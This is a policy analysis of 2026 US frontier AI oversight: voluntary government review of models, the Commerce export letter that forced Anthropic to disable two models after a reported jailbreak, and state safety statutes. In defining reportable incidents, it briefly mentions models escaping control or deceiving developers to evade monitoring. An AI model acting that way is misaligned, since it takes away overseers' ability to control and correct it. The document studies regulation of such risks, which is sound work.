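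The public knows about the framework's contents only from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, whose *Scoop* (2026) appeared on the day of the meeting, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although the order itself doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The exclusion is odd from a security point of view, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already copied.

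The exclusion also puts the leading Chinese open models outside the review, although a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach them anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

Even the companies at the briefing left without knowing how to approach the government, how long a review would take or who would have access to their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

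### Which developers take part

The government has not published a list of participants, but three companies have confirmed that they gave officials access to particular models or promised to.

| Developer | What the company has confirmed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government preview of GPT-5.6 before its release | June 2026, before the framework |
| Anthropic | A commitment to give early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security | June 30, before the framework |
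| Google | Government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release | July 2026, before the framework |
| OpenAI | Government review of Astra before release | By September 2, after the framework |

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a model that went through review after officials finished the framework. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model's cyber capabilities were "critical", the company's highest risk category. It slowed development and promised to let government agencies test Astra. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called the process voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." It is unclear from the interview whether the NSA formally designated Astra a covered frontier model.

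In *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic commits to more than the order calls for. The company promised to provide technical staff to work beside government evaluators, computing power for their tests, and access to its safeguards as well as its models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the August briefing, but that does not show that they have submitted a model.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee read the resulting reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord concerns the companies' own oversight and does not replace government testing.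 Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The case for a voluntary order

A voluntary order is quick to carry out. The framework was ready 60 days after Trump signed, and the government had reviewed Astra about a month after that. By contrast, Commerce never finished the reporting rule that followed Biden's order. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI after he testified in 2023, but that it had not. A statute would have come too late for anyone who wanted the government to test models in the summer of 2026.

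Agencies can also change the review quickly. If a new model passes every test in the benchmark, the NSA can write harder tests without first publishing a proposal and answering public comments. If a regulation specified the tests of hacking ability, they could be out of date before it took effect.

The best argument for voluntary review may be the cooperation it has drawn from companies. It has given officials access to the models as well as written answers about them. During the review of GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A statute could compel access, but it would be much harder to compel a company's engineers to help testers find weaknesses. Anthropic also worked with several agencies for about ten weeks while the administration developed its approach, so the officials who wrote the order had advice from a company that would have to use it.

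### The case against it

Developers can refuse voluntary review, which is its most obvious weakness. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if reviewers have too little time to find the risks. It also points out that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers, which would also be a problem under mandatory review.

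The government has a good reason to classify the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them and a hostile government could learn what American agencies fear most. Secrecy is harder to defend for the length of a review, the protection of trade secrets and the way officials choose trusted partners, where neither risk applies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

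In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the early discussions, although Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies at the August meeting. Large developers can plan for the review, but a company that was not briefed faces what the news site Semafor called a "complicated choice" about whether to opt in. It cannot tell whether its next model is likely to qualify, or what would happen to its code if it asked.

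The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA, which both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the tests are badly designed, no outside expert can notice. The federation, a science policy group, recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. It also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

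Research centres of this kind do not depend on AI developers for money, so they could catch technical errors without a commercial interest in the result. But several work for the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, and would be less useful as a check on political pressure. Published criteria for trusted partners would probably do more, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and officials now help decide who gets it under rules that are not public.

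### Is the review voluntary in practice?

Some critics think the voluntary review is coercive in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that companies cannot really decline. It cites the June export restriction on Anthropic and OpenAI's decision two weeks later, on June 26, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after White House offices asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and told users that the company had planned an open launch.

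The wider release came on July 9, after CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, had tested the model. The day before, Axios cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI had a legal right to release the model in June but still waited 13 days.

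The comparison with Anthropic is weaker evidence than the think tank suggests, because Anthropic had not refused a review. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and Commerce acted after learning of a way around the safeguards on a model that was already public. The episode shows that the government can force a model off the market even when its developer has cooperated, but not that it punishes developers for staying out of voluntary review. OpenAI had also been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

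Government purchasing also gives officials leverage, because a developer that wants national security business has a reason to stay on good terms with the NSA. On June 5 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable. The memorandum also directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their models and data centres, including through joint testing and shared information.

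The Congressional Research Service's account of the memorandum lists no requirement that suppliers join the pre-release review. But the Defense Department has shown it will use its position as a customer against a developer. Since February 2026 it has been fighting to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in a dispute that began over a contract for classified systems. A source familiar with the framework discussions told Axios that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

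Participation is therefore close to mandatory for a few American companies that sell closed models and need the government as a customer, or at least need to avoid its opposition. "Licensing" is too strong a word for the whole scheme, since it doesn't cover open models and no developer is known to have refused a review and suffered for it. Until one refuses, nobody can be sure how much pressure the administration would apply.

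For AI companies, an informal request can be worse than a licence requirement. An agency that denies a licence usually has to give a reason under a published standard, and the applicant can often challenge the decision in court, whereas a company that agrees to delay a model has no denial to challenge. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic wants the rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers. Both companies could gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive, but both have also had to withdraw or hold back a model at the government's request or order, without a published standard to argue from.

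## Export control law: the AI Diffusion Rule and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not access its two newest models without a licence. Within hours, Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. Commerce acted under export control law, which lets officials bind a company the same day and skip most of the procedure that an ordinary agency rule requires.

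Commerce had applied export control law to AI models once before. In the last week of Biden's presidency, it issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the requirement but left it in the regulations until November 2026.

### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to control exports of goods, software and technology for national security and foreign policy reasons. The president acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations and keeps a numbered list of controlled items. Exporters need a licence to send a listed item to certain destinations. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it is worried about the buyer or the use.

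The U.S. Code defines "export" to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner", including electronically, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. If Anthropic gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who is neither, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

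Section 4821 of title 50, *Administrative procedure* (U.S. Code, 2024), exempts actions under the act from the APA's provisions on notice and comment and on court review. BIS can therefore issue a binding rule without first proposing it or showing good cause. A company also cannot sue BIS under the APA for giving poor reasons, as the insurers sued the agency in *State Farm*. It can generally still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute, but those claims are much harder to win.

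One practical argument for the exemption is that an exporter who reads a proposed control can ship the goods before it takes effect. The 1979 export law contained the same exemption, in *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (U.S. Code, 2000), but added a clause on public participation that applied "to the extent practicable". Section 4821 has no such clause and requires only that two congressional committees receive advance notice, with an explanation, of any change to the regulations. The exemption does not mention the Congressional Review Act, so Congress can still use that act to overturn an export rule.

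### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, BIS released an interim final rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which took effect the same day. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, setting up a worldwide licensing system, sorting countries into tiers and capping exports to many of them. The rule also created entry 4E091 on the control list, which covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. This control applied only to closed models (Thompson Hine 2025), so a developer that published its weights needed no licence.

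The entry would have required authorisation to send a covered model's weights abroad or move them between foreign countries. Companies would also have had to treat certain training runs as a warning sign and check whether the resulting weights could end up in a country for which a licence was required. The entry covered the weights, so it did not restrict the use of a model over the internet.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule and to comment on it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On May 13, BIS announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and wanted the United States to "maintain global AI dominance". Companies and allied governments had also protested the rule.

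BIS stopped enforcing the rule almost four months after Trump took office on January 20, but the text remained law for another 18 months. In January 2026 Commerce confirmed to Congress's auditors that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) wrongly states that Trump "immediately rescinded the rule on retaking office", and *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) wrongly dates the rescission to May 2025. BIS itself described its action inconsistently. It wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF version of the same press release that it had "initiated" one.

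Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether BIS's announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, that the planned rescission was not yet final, so Congress had nothing to review. But it also concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before the refusal could take effect.

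Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO accepts that agencies can set priorities, and it had earlier exempted a twelve-month grace period for student loan repayments because borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. But Commerce had suspended the licence requirements for everyone, with no end date. It had also told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", so it could not easily present the decision as an internal matter.

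The decision had little practical effect. Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that Congress treats this step as if the agency had submitted the rule, which allows members to force a vote on cancelling it. But a resolution to cancel it would have needed either Trump's signature, against his own administration's policy, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. No vote is known to have followed.

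Exporters could ignore the rule, but it still existed. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the 2018 act, so a later administration could in principle have brought cases over exports made during the pause. Companies could have replied that they had relied on the press release, but the Supreme Court's e-cigarette ruling made such reliance less safe.

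Companies were also unsure which related rules BIS had stopped enforcing. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance clarifying that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to foreign branches of Chinese companies (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). BIS had introduced that requirement in 2023, more than a year before the diffusion rule.

### Formal rescission in November 2026

BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule only on November 19, as part of another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In the summary, BIS explains that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced" and that the change formalises the rescission it announced in May 2025.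 It gives no new argument there about whether model weights need protection.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed entry 4E091 and several licence exceptions. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing, and its controls on certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology still apply worldwide.

The rest of the November rule concerns chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre already serving such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exports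 of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting conditions.

The rule's timing seems to have depended more on politics than on procedure. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. BIS disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

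The 2018 act exempts Commerce from the APA's notice-and-comment section, although GAO had cited that section when it described the steps Commerce would need to take to rescind the diffusion rule. BIS repealed the rule without first publishing a proposal, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the repeal took effect. It could have repealed the rule this way at any time after January 2025. A future administration could use the same procedure to require licences for model weights again, with notice to two committees and no wait for public comments.

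### The letter to Anthropic

BIS can act even faster when dealing with one company, by sending it an "is informed" letter to notify it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter binds the company at once, and the government does not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop chip and equipment makers from supplying particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

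On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, for government bodies and selected companies, and Fable 5, a version for general use with additional safeguards. Three days later, it received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Violations carried civil and criminal penalties. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

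Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The letter became public on June 16, when Bloomberg published it. Two days later, a bipartisan group of House members demanded to know why Commerce had acted and whether rival companies should expect the same treatment, as Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and the European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory".

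After more than two weeks of negotiations, Commerce withdrew the letter on June 30, 18 days after sending it. S&P Global (2026) describes a partial reversal, but other accounts describe a full withdrawal. The same day, Anthropic made its promises of early access and help with government testing, which went beyond what Trump's voluntary order asked. Unlike the letter, the promises are not legally binding, but they have no end date.

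### The disputed security finding

The dispute began with a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, whom Rozenshtein quotes. By that account, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the letter as a last resort.

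Anthropic maintains that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws. The company argued that the government had known about those flaws before Fable 5 came out and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic also complained that it had received no specific details of the security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026).

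Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the testing institute in another part of Commerce. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and argued that they did not have to.

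Neither side has published the test results, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the finding was. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. That is easier to explain if officials acted because Anthropic had refused their request, which is part of Sacks's own account, than if they were concerned only about what Fable 5 could do. The executives' open letter supports Anthropic, but it is weak evidence unless the signatories had seen the finding.

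### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The letter required a licence to export the models, so much of its legality depends on whether remote use is an export. Someone in Paris who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. As Tech Policy Press points out, export controls developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item, and a hosted model is a service that anyone can call at any time. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

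| What the control covers | Legal argument | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Strong, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who can reach the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, because the rules cover information "necessary" to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who obtain such answers |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful, because the user receives no weights or code | Every foreign user |

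Controlling the weights would have been the legally safest option, but it would have done little about the jailbreak, since ordinary users never have the weights. It might have made matters worse by locking out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Controlling dangerous answers could justify a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. The letter also named the models rather than particular answers.

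Commerce's past statements count against a ban on all remote use. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that BIS also saw no export when foreign users ran software on American servers, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Foreign use of Fable 5 fits these conditions fairly closely.

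The Harvard Law Review essay examines Commerce's likely reply that access to a model can amount to a release of its technology because of distillation. A developer abroad could ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But under the existing regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS has also stated that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. If the possibility of slow and imperfect reconstruction does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a model's answers one.

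The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. This is less convincing because it conflicts with the company's better argument, that users never receive the model. Anthropic could hardly argue that and also claim to have disseminated the model to them.

In the letter, Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but it applied the licence requirement to people from everywhere, so a Canadian engineer at Anthropic needed permission under a rule that does not concern Canada. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section fits the models better, but it authorises controls on exports, so whether it covers remote use remains unresolved.

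In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use, and Rozenshtein reads it as a sign that Commerce lacked the power to control such use. His inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and one chamber cannot change the meaning of a statute that both chambers passed in 2018. The BIS opinions are stronger evidence because they show how BIS understood its own regulations for more than a decade.

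The November rule supports the same reading. Five months after the letter, BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres. It put the licence requirement on the chips rather than declaring that renting computing power was an export. The requirement includes chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them for such customers. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote computing without entirely overturning it.

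The export control entry for model weights, 4E091, was still law in June 2026, and Commerce could have resumed enforcing it against any model above the threshold. Most commentary missed this option. The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether Commerce could have used such an entry, but calls this unlikely on the grounds that BIS had rescinded the diffusion rule. Resuming enforcement would have meant reviving a rule Commerce had publicly called "ill-conceived", and the entry would not have covered ordinary users.

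Sanctions law would not have been easier to use. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to bar some cloud services to Russia, but the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Legion Legaltech sued the government over the letter on June 23, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release under the statute or the regulations. Commerce withdrew the letter a week later. Courts often dismiss a case once the order it challenges is withdrawn, so a judge became less likely to decide whether Commerce can issue such a letter again.

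### The "supply chain risk" designation

The letter was the government's second major action against Anthropic in 2026. In February, the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk after the dispute over its contract for classified systems. Such a designation works through government purchasing, so it can keep a supplier's products out of military work but does not stop the supplier from selling to everyone else. The export letter instead took the models away from private customers worldwide and was not about government contracts.

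Rozenshtein considers the designation "legally dubious" and the export letter at least plausible on its face. Yet Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in mid-June 2026, four months after the Defense Department acted, whereas the export dispute was over in 18 days. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle the export dispute quickly because it had to withdraw its two newest models from all users. The government also had a reason to hurry, since a long ban on a leading American model could have damaged confidence in the whole industry.

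Some observers suspect that the letter was another punishment for the same quarrel. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when he celebrated the letter and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic. But Hegseth does not run Commerce, and his remark is better evidence of his own view of the company than of Lutnick's reasons. Commerce did not publish an explanation, so it had no official record it could use to rebut the charge.

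### The case for a statute

Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something similar in an essay on AI policy. He wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks in light of an outside assessment, and he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei has a commercial interest in how such a law is written, but he made the proposal a few days before the letter targeted his company.

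An outside assessment would have helped most in June, when the two sides disagreed about a technical fact and no neutral body had reported on it. A published standard would have let Anthropic argue that Fable 5 met it, or that GPT-5.5 also failed it. Neither safeguard would necessarily slow the government. Congress could allow a temporary order on the day officials find a problem and require an assessment and a hearing within a few weeks. The June letter lasted 18 days, so this process might not have been faster for Anthropic, but it would have given the company a decision it could challenge.

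Members of both parties raised the lack of rules at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that Commerce was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models.

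When a Democratic member of Congress asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with voluntary review, Kessler, the head of BIS, answered that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer implied that developers that had not received a letter could also face a licence requirement under export control law if they stayed outside the voluntary process.

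This threat depends on the legal theory that remote use of a model is an export, which no court is known to have accepted. If the theory is right, Commerce can already shut down almost any hosted American model with a letter, and a statute like the one Rozenshtein and Amodei want would limit that power. If it is wrong, the same statute would give the government a new power over models. People who agree that the June letter was a bad way to make policy can therefore still disagree about whether Congress should replace it with a statute.

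## State statutes in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed statutes on the safety of frontier AI, but Congress has not. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Each statute requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

### The veto of SB 1047

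California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further and would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

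Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to covering models based on their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law on the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He was open to state regulation, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

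Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, objected in a statement from his office that the companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable and seldom served the public well.

Newsom asked outside experts to advise the state, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The new bill adopted key elements of the experts' report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

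SB 53 only partly addresses Newsom's objections. It has no oversight board or shutdown requirement, and developers write their own safety standards. Incident reports and a yearly review of the law's definitions should also produce some of the evidence he wanted. However, the law still identifies models by training compute, and it adds a revenue test for its main duties, which takes it even further from covering the small, specialised models that worried him. The legislature conceded in the bill's findings that such models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

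The veto message had also called for "severe consequences for bad actors". SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the state can fine. The bill Newsom signed has much the same target as the one he had vetoed but imposes far lighter duties.

### What the three statutes require

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois copied much of its wording, as can be seen by comparing the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

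| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anyone training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Large frontier developers | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from January 1, 2028 |
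| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year for large developers, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a financial services office for registration | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for registration |
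| Introduced | January 7, 2025 | March 27, 2025 | January 24, 2025; AI text filed May 11, 2026 |
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

All three laws centre on a safety framework, in which a large developer must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside testers. The framework must also cover the risks of the developer using its own models internally. The laws don't prescribe how the developer must deal with each subject. California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which may give New York's Attorney General a better case against a vague framework.

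When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report to the state, normally every three months, on any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

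Developers below the revenue line have fewer duties. They must report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. But the penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold and hid a fatal accident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

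The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or injury. An incident without casualties qualifies if it causes catastrophic property damage. It also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. California's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition, which includes a theft of weights that leads to property damage.

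### What the legislatures left to agencies

California's SB 53 gives no agency a general power to write rules. The Office of Emergency Services designs the system for reporting incidents. From 2027 the Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

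New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services much more discretion. The office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information developers would have to provide after an incident. It also runs a registration system. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's main owners and contacts, and the developer renews it every two years. The office can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day.

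Registration will produce a public list of the companies covered, which neither SB 53 nor Trump's voluntary review provides. But it is not a licence in the ordinary sense, because the act gives the office no express power to refuse to register a developer on safety grounds.

Illinois has a similar registration system with annual renewal, but its legislature wrote the audit rules into the statute. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The statute refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" for the audit method but does not assign an agency to define them. Such standards are well established for company accounts but not for frontier AI, so the first auditors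 will have considerable influence over what the duty means.

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which slightly overstates what they check.

The three states also allow federal standards to replace some of their own. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, rule or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as SB 53. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law, even if the standard is only guidance. New York has the same arrangement. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its whole act only if that standard also required independent audits.

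### How New York rewrote its statute

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of it. This method, known as a chapter amendment, lets a governor sign a bill in return for a promise to amend it later. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul approved the bill on the condition that the legislature pass the changes.

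Hochul's reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Industry lobbying also played a part. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed a clash between technology companies, which put pressure on the bill, and its sponsors, who wanted stronger guardrails.

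New York's original RAISE Act bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or costing more than $100 million, according to BillTrack50. The amendment replaced the act's main article with one based largely on California's SB 53. It identified large developers by revenue instead of spending on compute, lowered the penalties, and kept the 72-hour deadline. Earlier drafts had included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

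Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, 98 days after the original act became law. Until then, New York's official text was one that lawmakers had promised to replace. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a guide for developers, explained the agreed version rather than the enacted one. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on March 19, and the amendment moved the date to January 1, 2027. On a literal reading, the first version was therefore in force for eight days.

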